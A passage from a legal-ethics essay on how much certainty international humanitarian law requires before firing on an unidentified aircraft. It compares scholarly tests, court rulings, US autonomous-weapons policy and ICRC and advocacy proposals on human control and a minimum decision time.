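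**Evidence that fits both possibilities.** An air strike in Iraq shows how this balancing can go wrong. On 21 September 2015, the US-led coalition destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, killing four people. It believed that the Islamic State group was using the buildings. According to Just Security, a drone had watched the site for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, and no women or children. Analysts took the gate as a sign of controlled access, and did not find the lack of weapons unusual because the group avoided displaying them at its headquarters.

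Men opening a gate are just as consistent with a family home. Haque argues that such evidence brings an attacker no closer to verifying the target, and that the duty to verify requires the attacker to look for evidence that does not fit a civilian explanation. The coalition had no evident reason to hurry, since it did not report that its forces were at risk or that fighters were about to escape. In Haque's view, the strike therefore failed his minimum standard and raised no hard question about urgency.

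The warship's operator can use the same idea in seconds. The contact's speed and its silence after a radio call fit both a bomber and an airliner, so neither should change the operator's belief much, although the silence may fit one better than the other. Signals from a bomber's targeting radar should change it more, because an airliner has no reason to emit them. Of five facts on the display, four may not help the operator tell a bomber from an airliner.

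**Above the minimum.** Haque does not think that reasonable belief is always enough. The required certainty rises as the threat falls, and it rises quickly, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop a dangerous person from killing one. Schmitt and Schauss report his example of a soldier who sees three armed men:

- If the men pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier must be *reasonably convinced* that they are insurgents.
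- If they seem about to attack a comparable number of soldiers or civilians, the soldier must be *reasonably confident* of it.
- If they seem about to attack a substantially greater number, *reasonable belief* is enough.

Suppose an aircraft is either a bomber that would kill 200 sailors or an airliner carrying 200 passengers. The operator then needs to be reasonably confident that it is a bomber, which is a higher standard than reasonable belief. If the ship has 5,000 people aboard, reasonable belief is enough. A larger crew would not lower the standard further, though it would if the standard depended only on the number of lives at stake.

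### Objections to the rising threshold

Ferzan (2019) shares much of Haque's framework but rejects this part of it. In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan proposes replacing reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Ferzan thinks tests that depend on what a soldier believes create conceptual and practical problems. A preponderance test also leaves out the comparison of how many people would die on each side. Ferzan then argues that relying on the difference between killing and letting die above the threshold counts that difference twice.

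Ferzan adds that, in any case, the difference deserves little weight when soldiers owe duties to one another. This fits the warship well, because protecting the sailors is the operator's job. That duty is a good reason for the operator to accept personal danger for their sake, but it is less obviously a reason to shift the danger onto passengers who have no part in the fight.

Schmitt and Schauss make a more legal objection, that Haque imports moral philosophy into the law. This seems right about his three levels of belief, which no state seems to have adopted. It is much less convincing about his minimum, since international judges have used nearly the same words.

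### Corn's tiers

Geoffrey Corn bases his thresholds on American constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts require the police to have more evidence for more serious intrusions. Corn instead requires more evidence when the consequences of attacking the wrong target are more serious. Schmitt and Schauss set out the four resulting tiers, and the last column below gives what each term roughly means to an American lawyer.

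| Proposed target | Evidence required | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy military personnel and equipment | Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, but less than a likelihood |
| Objects normally in civilian use | Probable cause | A fair probability |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance | More likely than not |
| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Clear and convincing proof | Highly probable |

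The table suits an attacker who knows roughly what kind of target they face. A commander who sees a column of tanks where only the enemy has tanks needs little more evidence. But the warship's operator cannot choose a row without first deciding whether the contact is a military aircraft, which is what is in doubt. A 30% chance that the contact is hostile might be enough if the operator treats it as enemy equipment, which requires only reasonable suspicion, but may well not be enough if the operator treats it as a civil aircraft in military use.

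Corn's second factor, the operational setting, raises the required evidence where mistakes are more likely, as in airspace used by airliners. The lowest tier is therefore hard to defend for a contact near a civil air route. Corn's scheme still only partly supports the view that doubt forbids the shot, because its lowest tier allows attacks on people who are more likely than not to be civilians.

### The test in court

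In Stanislav Galić's case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's test was whether it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. The test does not mention the target's value, so it can be read as setting a minimum, much like Haque's, that applies regardless of that value. The similar test for objects in Radovan Karadžić's appeal supports this reading, although neither case involved an officer with seconds to save a ship.

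Criminal courts also have a different task from the operator's. In 2004 the tribunal's appeal judges held, in the case of the Bosnian Croat officer Tihomir Blaškić, that the presumption that a person is a civilian when in doubt is for soldiers deciding whether to attack. At trial, the prosecution has to prove that the victim was a civilian, so an acquittal doesn't show that the soldier was entitled to fire. Writing in Articles of War, Schmitt cites the same judgment as authority that the presumption about persons is customary law.

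Israel's Supreme Court set a more demanding test in December 2006, when it ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants. The court did not ban the policy, but it required well-founded and thoroughly verified information about a suspect's identity and activities, and placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. It also ruled out attacks where soldiers could use less harmful means, such as arrest, and called for an independent investigation after an attack.

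Supporters of a minimum can cite the ruling as evidence that a court will insist on verification even when a state says its citizens are in danger. But the judges were considering operations that the army could plan for days and often postpone. No one can verify a target that thoroughly in 100 seconds, and the court did not have to decide what the law requires when there is so little time.

### Washington's change of position

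This view starts from a presumption of civilian status, which the Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual rejected. The manual required commanders to decide in good faith on the information available and barred attacks on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds. According to Just Security, its 1,236 pages never discussed the duty to verify targets, although a 1956 US Army manual had required attackers to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that their objectives were military.

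The position was also hard to reconcile with earlier US statements. In 1999 the United States joined a 1996 treaty on landmines that repeats the Protocol's presumption about objects in identical words. As Schmitt points out in Articles of War, the letter submitting the treaty to the Senate described that obligation as already customary law for all weapons.

Critics of the manual had very different views on how much certainty the law requires. In 2016 Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, writing for Just Security, urged the Pentagon to require officers to presume that a person was a civilian when there was little or no reason to think otherwise, when the preponderance of evidence pointed to a civilian, or when the officer was "not fairly confident" that the target was lawful. The Pentagon did not adopt the proposal that year. Haque's *Misdirected* (2017) called the manual's approach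 to doubt "unreasonable and dangerous". In 2019 a US Army and Marine Corps handbook told troops to treat people and objects of doubtful status as civilian, but only as a matter of practice, for operational and policy reasons.

The July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's manual turned that practice into law as the Pentagon understands it. Under the revised manual, for example, a commander must presume that a person is a civilian if no information suggests that the person belongs to the armed forces. The warship's crew therefore may not fire on a contact that shows no sign of hostility, however exposed they may feel.

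In the revision, the Pentagon accepted the presumption but did not state how much confidence is needed to rebut it. The new passage requires information to "indicate" that the target is a military objective, and omits the 2016 proposal's phrase about being fairly confident. Some military lawyers still objected that a presumption could make American forces hesitate. Schmitt acknowledges this risk and hopes training will reduce it.

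### Applying the tests at 20 km

Suppose that the percentage on the display is sound, several sensors support it, and the operator has no time for another check. The tests then give these results for an aircraft with a 30% or a 70% chance of being hostile:

| Test | 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack with any doubt | Fails | Fails |
| Galić: reasonable to believe | Fails | Probably passes |
| Ferzan: preponderance of the evidence | Fails | Passes |
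| Haque: crew and passengers equal in number | Fails | Doubtful |
| Haque: crew far larger | Fails | Probably passes |
| Corn: contact treated as an enemy aircraft | May pass | Passes |
| Corn: contact treated as a civil aircraft in military use | Doubtful | Passes |
| Israel's Supreme Court: thorough verification | Fails | Probably fails |
| US manual since 2023 | Probably fails | May pass |

The entries are judgements, because only Ferzan's test translates neatly into percentages. Haque gives no figure at which evidence "clearly" outweighs the opposing evidence, and reasonable people would disagree about whether 70 to 30 qualifies. The Israeli test comes from planned strikes on individuals and applies here only by analogy.

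At a 30% probability that the aircraft is hostile, almost every test forbids the shot, and the exception depends on choosing Corn's lowest tier for a contact that is probably an airliner. The case for requiring a minimum probability is therefore strongest when the operator does not believe the aircraft is hostile but wants to fire because of what would happen if it were. At 70%, some tests permit the shot and others forbid it, so a defender of the view that doubt forbids the shot has to explain why a well-supported belief that the aircraft is hostile is still too weak to justify firing.

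### If holding fire costs the ship

Haque accepts that sailors may die because an operator obeyed a rule about doubt. On his account, soldiers must take whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty. They must also take further precautions, unless these would add substantially more risk for the soldiers than they would remove for civilians. If they are unwilling or unable to do so, "they must hold their fire". The moral reason is the difference between killing and letting die. An operator who destroys an airliner kills its passengers, but if the operator holds fire and a bomber sinks the ship, the bomber's crew kills the sailors.

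That reply will not comfort the sailors, but the law already requires soldiers to accept some danger to protect civilians. A soldier may not shoot everyone in a crowd because one of them might have a bomb. There is a similar answer to the objection that an enemy could exploit the rule by flying like an airliner. The Protocol bans killing by pretending to be a civilian, so the law holds the attacker responsible for the deception and does not put real airliners at risk because of it. However, the ban does not stop an enemy who is willing to break it.

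Holding fire is also less dangerous than the objection assumes, because the ship may still be able to defend itself with decoys, jamming and a close-in gun such as the Phalanx once the aircraft comes within 20 km. If these defences would stop half of all attacks and there is a 70% chance that the aircraft is a bomber, holding fire leaves a 35% chance that an attack gets through (0.7 × 0.5). If the long-range missile has a 90% chance of destroying its target, firing cuts this to 3.5% but carries a 27% chance of destroying an airliner. Firing therefore reduces the danger to the ship by 31.5 percentage points, which is less than half the 70% chance that the aircraft is a bomber.

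With those figures, a strict operator gives up a large but not overwhelming benefit to avoid a serious chance of killing everyone on an airliner. If the close-in defences were useless, holding fire would leave the full 70% chance of a successful attack, and it would be much harder to accept a demand for more than a reasonable belief. The minimum would still apply, because poor defences make the ship more vulnerable but don't make the aircraft more likely to be a bomber.

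The operator may also learn what the contact is after holding fire. If it releases a missile, its identity is no longer in doubt, and the ship may attack the missile without any risk of mistaking it for an airliner. A missile released 20 km away would arrive in 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 29 seconds at 700 metres a second.

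## The view that the lawful decision is made before the alarm

A ship has less than three seconds to respond to a missile flying at 700 metres a second if its radar first detects the missile 2 km away. Nobody can verify a target in that time, so navies decide beforehand what their close-in guns may fire at. On the third view, the same reasoning applies to the unidentified aircraft. Whether the shot is lawful depends mainly on decisions people made before the alarm sounded: how engineers designed and tested the system, what criteria commanders set for firing, and where and when the crew switched it on.

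### How a ship authorises its gun in advance

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which more than twenty other states have adopted, can fire without operator input, but people authorise its use in stages. The state tests the gun and reviews whether it is lawful, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of its parties for any new weapon. Commanders write rules of engagement. The captain then decides when to allow automatic fire, knowing what else is flying nearby.

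The firing criteria have to be measurable by radar. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) mentions anti-missile systems that use speed and heading. Those criteria work well against a missile flying at 700 metres a second, because no airliner in service flies that fast, but they work badly against an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, which may be an airliner.

During the watch, the operator mainly has to judge whether the captain's assumptions still hold. If the ship's own helicopter turns back early, or a civil flight strays towards the ship, the operator can take the gun out of automatic mode. Once a missile is three seconds away, the operator has little left to decide except whether to interfere.

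The best argument for this view is that preparation can do things that no amount of care in the last 100 seconds can. A captain can load the civil flight plans, agree a radio frequency with air traffic controllers and keep the ship away from the busiest routes. If another ship's radar picks up the contact 50 km further out, the operator has 300 seconds instead of 100. A force that deploys an untested display near a busy air route has already failed to take care, and a conscientious operator may not be able to correct that failure.

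The treaty partly supports this view. At the drafting conference, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could carry out the treaty's duty to verify targets. As Sari explains, state practice has since moved away from that reading. The British manual extends responsibility to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Under the manual, responsibility depends on whether a person has any discretion in how the attack proceeds, and an operator who can refuse to fire has some.

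In a passage that Sari quotes, Marco Sassòli accepts that planners may be "temporally and geographically removed from the attack", provided they define the parameters by which the machine attacks and make sure it has the information to apply them. The second condition is hard to meet on the warship, where the machine lacks the information to tell whether the aircraft is civilian.

### What US policy requires

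The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon.

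A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that many people inside the department believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Lawfare, an online forum on national security law, explains that the directive in fact bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need an extra review.

Most of the directive's requirements apply before a system is used. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the system will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The system must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or request the operator's input. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

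Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Weapons like Phalanx are exempt if an operator supervises them and they defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers only "materiel targets", a phrase that fits a missile better than an aircraft with people aboard.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from review by the three officials, though the testing rules still apply. The warship's missile is in this group because a person approves each shot, even if that person relies almost entirely on the software's "hostile, 70%". Including a human decision can therefore reduce senior scrutiny of the software behind that decision.

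It is unclear how often the senior review has been used. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

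The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems but also for faster adoption. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted the judgement of commanders and operators. Those changes would undermine the third view in particular, because it relies on work done before the alarm.

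Others wanted to keep more of the existing policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, which would make the policy a statutory duty. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

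### Four parts of verifying a target

How much of the legal work people can finish in advance depends on what verification involves. Sari divides it into four parts:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Assessing reliability**, which means asking how far to trust that information. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual puts this first in its list of feasible precautions.
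- **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the facts make the target a military objective. This is the only part that Article 57 states expressly.
- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier work was about.

In a planned NATO strike, different people do these jobs at different times. Analysts compile a folder on the target and others check the sources. Staff, advised by lawyers, then consider whether it is a lawful target, and a commander approves it. The crew makes a positive identification just before firing. This partly supports the third view, since the person who fires has rarely done all of these jobs.

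But the crew still has to verify the target. The staff assess it from a folder, possibly weeks before anyone attacks it, and an enemy headquarters may have moved out of the building in the meantime. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, therefore, putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify it.

NATO has a shorter procedure for unexpected targets, in which one team may do all four parts in quick succession. The warship's operator faces an extreme version of this.

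### Why switching a weapon on does not finish the job

Sari's central argument is that some of the duty to verify must remain after a crew activates a weapon that will find its own target, however well the crew prepared. The duty concerns the particular object under attack, not its class, and at activation there is no particular object to check yet.

International judges have also insisted on looking at the particular target. In the 2009 appeal of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, the judges refused to use the character of a zone to decide whether attacks there were lawful. Similarly, under the Harvard manual, an airliner does not lose its protection just by straying into a no-fly zone.

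How much remains to be done after activation varies with the weapon. The Israeli Harpy munition circles over a chosen area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that those radars are lawful targets and how close a match has to be. The machine then gathers the information, assesses it and confirms the individual target. Sari considers the machine's share of the work modest because the signal it matches is also the feature that defines the class of target.

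Sari contrasts this with a more independent use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that recognises targets with a camera. In standard use, an operator assigns it a particular target. Sari imagines sending it to search for air-defence vehicles and artillery whose positions are unknown. It would recognise them by the appearance it has learned, which is only a proxy for the facts that make them lawful targets.

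The same problem affects the duties that come after verification. Nobody can fully weigh the expected civilian harm, or choose the least harmful means of attack, before knowing which target the weapon will attack and what is near it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its information back to a person, which takes time. It can do the weighing itself, which current systems cannot do well. Or it can be programmed to break off whenever civilians may be at risk, which is safest for civilians but would let some bombers through near an air route.

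### The Red Cross objection

The ICRC takes a different view in a 2026 paper that Sari discusses. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. In the ICRC's view, these decisions "cannot be delegated to machine processes" because they depend on context and values, which a general target profile cannot capture.

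Since nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC concludes that people must assess, at activation, the legality of every strike that might follow anywhere in the area and period of use. It therefore wants limits on the targets, duration, area and circumstances of use. It also warns that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own.

Sari thinks this position is unstable. An operator cannot classify an object that the machine has not found. If only people may make legal assessments, every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari therefore argues that the ICRC should drop the absolute rule against delegation and ask whether the machine can do each part well enough.

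The ICRC has a better answer than Sari acknowledges. On an empty stretch of sea, a captain may have good reason to believe that anything approaching at 700 metres a second in the next hour will be a missile. That belief applies to each object before the radar detects it. The gun still has to check that an object is moving that fast, but this is close to a measurement, and the captain has already made the legal judgement.

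Near an air route, no captain could reasonably believe the same about everything flying at 250 metres a second. The ICRC would not let the crew switch on a weapon that chose between bombers and airliners by itself, whereas Sari would allow it if the weapon could verify targets reliably enough. In Sari's view, a machine that holds fire when its confidence is below a suitable level is applying the rule of doubt, and the legal question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level.

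On Sari's view, the duty to do everything feasible still requires human involvement, other things being equal, if people can verify a target with more confidence than the machine can. A force may delegate all four parts only if the machine meets the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. An operator with 100 seconds and a working radio can still add something, so the case for full delegation is much weaker here than against a missile three seconds away.

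### The four parts in 100 seconds

The crew can divide the work on the unidentified aircraft like this:

| Part | Before the alarm | In the 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Load flight plans and civil codes, and link to other radars | Read the track and make a radio challenge |
| Assessing reliability | Test how often "hostile, 70%" is right, and in what conditions | Check whether the sensors agree and whether conditions resemble the tests |
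| Legal characterisation | Decide which signs together justify treating an aircraft as a military objective | Apply those criteria and notice facts that they leave out |
| Individuation | Build a display that makes it hard to confuse two tracks | Confirm that the missile will go to the track that the operator challenged |

Suppose the captain's criteria require both signals from a bomber's targeting radar and a course away from any civil route. If the aircraft shows both, the operator can apply the criteria in a few seconds. If the display shows only 70% confidence and the aircraft's crew does not answer the radio, the aircraft does not meet the criteria and the operator holds fire. In both cases the captain made the difficult decision hours earlier, with time to take legal advice.

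The decision is harder if the aircraft meets both criteria but also answers on a civil code. The captain may not have planned for that combination. The code could be a deception, or the system could have attached another aircraft's radar signals to an airliner's track. If the captain can't be reached, the operator has to judge what the conflicting signs mean. Better criteria make such cases rarer, but no one can write a rule for every combination of signs.

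Deciding earlier doesn't lower the standard of certainty. A captain who authorises fire at anything with a 30% chance of being hostile has made a bad legal decision, even with plenty of time to think, and the operator who acts on it still attacks an aircraft that is probably civilian.

### Machines that make fewer mistakes than soldiers

Some writers go further and question whether human judgement should be the benchmark. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is not swayed by fear, when the fair comparison is with real soldiers.

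Wood derives a similar standard from the law. The rule of distinction governs how people use weapons, so a weapon that sometimes selects the wrong target is not unlawful for that reason alone. When machines have to recognise enemy uniforms, Wood asks that they do so at a level "comparable to that of a human combatant in a similar situation". A person's legal duty also depends on what they can see, so infantry clearing a trench may have to recognise that a wounded enemy is helpless, even though a pilot overhead could not.

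Wood argues that recognition is often simple in wars between regular armies, because a tank or a fighter jet is a military objective whatever its crew intends. Where recognition is harder, the commander has to restrict the weapon's use. For example, an autonomous anti-tank weapon might attack civilian construction vehicles that resemble armoured vehicles. Wood would then ask whether such construction vehicles are likely to be present, whether a more discriminating weapon is available, and whether the risk to civilians outweighs the military advantage. Airliners pose a similar problem for a warship near an air route, so even Wood's approach may rule out automatic fire there.

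If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, it seems that a force may prefer it. Suppose operators mistake three airliners in a hundred for attackers and a machine mistakes two. Insisting on the operators would then mean accepting more passenger deaths so that a person makes the decision. Anyone who insists on them needs a reason other than protecting civilians, such as the moral importance of having a human decide to kill.

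### Conditions that the tests did not cover

Engineers can only use tests to estimate how often a machine will err in the next war, and passing every test can prove less than it seems to. A classifier with a 1% chance of mistaking any given airliner for an attacker still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To support an error rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

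Even that calculation assumes that the airliners in the trials fly like the ones the ship will meet. War changes how they fly. Closed airspace pushes airliners off their usual routes, jamming can upset their navigation, and crews may descend or turn back without warning. With invented error rates, this is how a change in traffic could reverse the comparison:

| | Ordinary flights mistaken for attackers | Unusual flights mistaken for attackers | All flights, 5% unusual | All flights, 50% unusual |
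|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 10.5% |
| Operators | 3% | 8% | 3.25% | 5.5% |

The machine makes fewer mistakes overall than the operators in tests where 5% of flights are unusual, but almost twice as many when half are unusual. On these figures, it is better only when fewer than one flight in seven is unusual, and the people who chose the test flights may not have known what the proportion would be in war.

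Wood expects the mistakes of a reliable system to be "fairly predictable". That is plausible for construction vehicles, which a commander can find out about before sending the weapon, but less plausible when an enemy is trying to cause the mistakes by flying like an airliner. If the navy responds by loosening the criteria, real airliners are in more danger.

The Department of Defense anticipates some of this. Its directive provides for monitoring to detect when a change in the design or the surroundings calls for more testing. A weapon that needed senior officials' approval must go back to them if the algorithms, the setting or the enemy's countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. These rules are sensible for a new model or a new theatre of war, but air traffic can change in an afternoon, long before anyone could finish new tests.

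Supporters of the machine can fairly answer that nobody has tested the operators in those unfamiliar conditions either. People also rely on their training, and an operator who has seen only ordinary traffic may misread a diverted airliner. Unfamiliar conditions therefore do not automatically favour a person, but they do remove the evidence for preferring the machine. A fault in shared software can also affect every ship in the fleet at once, while operators are less likely to all make the same error on the same day.

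A commander could therefore rely on the machine where the tests resemble the situation, and restrict it or switch it off where they don't. If it is off, nobody can respond in time to a missile three seconds away, but an operator can still ask the crew of an aircraft 100 seconds away who they are.

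## The view that a weapon which leaves no time to judge may not be used

The ship's operator has 100 seconds to find out who is flying the aircraft only if nothing else takes up that time. The software might not recommend a shot until four seconds before the aircraft reaches 20 km, or the navy might give one operator ten contacts to approve at once. In both cases a person still presses the key, but on the fourth view that person has not made the judgement the law requires. The navy must therefore, on this view, slow the weapon down, confine it to places where the judgement is easier, or stop using it.

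### Approval without judgement

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opens with an imaginary case. An intelligence officer on a destroyer sees a fast attack craft approaching a carrier group. The software displays a confidence score of 94% and a recommendation to engage. The officer has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signals the software matched come from the vessel in the picture, or whether the software's training data included that type of hull. The officer approves the strike, and the system logs the approval.

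The legal argument is that the targeting rules bind people, so a person must verify the target. No person has done so if the officer could only repeat the software's answer and nobody had made a sound judgement in advance that covered this vessel. A captain's advance judgement can be enough for missiles over an empty sea, but not for aircraft near an air route.

The best legal ground for the fourth view is Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack. That choice includes the decision to use this weapon in this way, and the argument does not depend on a new treaty. Opponents can reply that the duty to verify extends only to what is feasible, and that nothing more was feasible in the time. But the force created the shortage of time when it chose the weapon, the point at which the software makes a recommendation, and the number of contacts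 each operator handles. If that shortage were an excuse, a state could reduce its legal duties by buying faster weapons.

But the argument has limits. Article 57 sets no minimum time for a decision, and the enemy causes some of the shortage of time, as when a missile approaches a ship at 700 metres a second. The argument works against a force that could practicably have given its operator more time and didn't.

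### What control requires of the operator

Campaigners say such weapons lack *meaningful human control*. Human Rights Watch (2025) told diplomats that it and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign it co-founded, have consistently called for such control over the use of force. The phrase has no settled legal definition. ARI takes three conditions for it from a study of air defence by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts: operators must understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of deferring to it.

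On the warship, the operator therefore needs the track, the codes and the radar signals as well as the label "hostile, 70%" and its record of errors, and enough time to compare them. An operator who sees only the label has almost nothing to assess, even with 100 seconds. Finally, the operator must be free to refuse, so the weapon must not fire after the operator says no, and the navy must not punish reasonable caution.

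The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) links human control to the rules of proportionality and precaution. It holds that a person must judge proportionality because that judgement depends on values and on an interpretation of the situation. Precaution requires that users can adjust or cancel a weapon's effects if necessary. The proportionality argument is a good reason for a person to weigh the civilian harm, but it doesn't show that the person must do so in the last 100 seconds.

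### The Red Cross position in late 2026

The ICRC holds that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that ended on 4 September 2026. The ICRC's delegate said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, so the ICRC's position is narrower than the campaigners' slogan might suggest.

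But the ICRC also wants two new rules, set out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, including those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact and those whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, because they might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again urged a specific ban.

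The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A tank stays military, but the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon set to attack the bus may arrive after the bus has become a civilian object again.

The ban on targeting people would probably not protect the passengers on an airliner, because the weapon's target profile would represent an aircraft, even with 200 people inside. The restriction to objects that are military by nature would help more, since it would forbid autonomous weapons from attacking an airliner, even one carrying troops. But a weapon that may attack only bombers can still mistake an airliner for a bomber. The ICRC describes both rules as additions to existing IHL, so they are not evidence that the law already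 forbids such weapons.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require by law at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Operational commanders could waive the wait if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI wants the armed forces to have to justify taking a person out of the decision, whereas Pentagon policy now requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

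ARI does not present five seconds as sufficient, because operators would also need training, displays that show the basis for the system's recommendations, and commanders who expect operators to question those recommendations. A second proposal would require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The certification would include a record of the system's training data, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for.

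The proposal is unclear about what happens if the operator does nothing. ARI writes that the minimum wait would make human approval the norm, but a weapon that fires after five seconds unless someone stops it would also comply. A statute would have to require approval as well as the wait.

ARI bases its five-second lower limit on research into drivers who take back control of automated cars. It reports that people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that understanding improves until about seven seconds, with little gain after that. ARI calls this a close civilian analogy, chosen because there is so little research on weapons operators. However, a driver mostly needs to know where the other cars are and how they are moving. The ship's radar already shows the operator where the aircraft is, and the difficulty is identifying it.

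The evidence for an upper limit is weaker. In a study of combat identification, a support system was significantly less effective when its position updates were about ten seconds late. That finding concerns delayed data and doesn't show that an operator with a live picture does worse after ten seconds of thought.

ARI also cites the British Tornado that an American Patriot battery shot down in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds. It concludes that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less. If that is right, five seconds is also too short. ARI accepts that its minimum would not have solved the problem in that case, and says only that it could make a solution possible. The evidence somewhat supports the claim that one or two seconds are too few, but it doesn't show that the minimum should be five. The driving research would fit seven at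 least as well.

**The exemption for defence.** It is not obvious whether the exemption removes the interceptor case. ARI's clearest examples of exempt weapons are those that stop incoming munitions, such as the Trophy system, which protects vehicles from rockets. The minimum would apply to lethal decisions about "people or platforms", and an aircraft with a crew is both. But ARI also describes the minimum as a rule for engagements that are not time-critical, and a navy could argue that 100 seconds is time-critical. The more natural test is whether the defence can tolerate a five-second wait:

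| Situation | Time available | Distance closed in five seconds | Share of the time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 45 km from the ship, which must decide by 20 km | 100 seconds | 1.25 km | 5% |
| Missile released 20 km from the ship | 29 seconds | 3.5 km | 17% |
| Missile first detected 2 km from the ship | Under 3 seconds | 3.5 km | More than all of it |
| Fighter and aircraft 2 km apart, flying head-on | Under 4 seconds | 2.75 km | More than all of it |

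By that test, the exemption covers the missile 2 km away but not the unidentified aircraft. The five-second minimum would then seldom matter for the ship's operator, because the label will usually have been on the display for much longer. But if the label changed to "hostile" when the aircraft was at 21 km, the ship could not fire until the aircraft had reached 19.75 km, and the operator would have a few seconds to ask what had changed.

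The rule would affect the pilot more. If the fighter's computer first recommends a shot at 2 km, the two aircraft will pass each other before the five seconds are over. The pilot would have to identify the other aircraft sooner, or turn and come alongside it.

### What states agreed in 2026

Diplomats have argued over similar questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

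The main disagreement is whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement and control beforehand. Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, put this question to delegates in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

The argument continued in 2026, when the chair changed the phrase "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. Britain said that judgement must be human, but that human mechanisms are only one part of control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both judgement and control. It also asked states to keep two safeguards in the draft: the ability to deactivate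 the weapon and an assurance that only a person can change its targets or mission.

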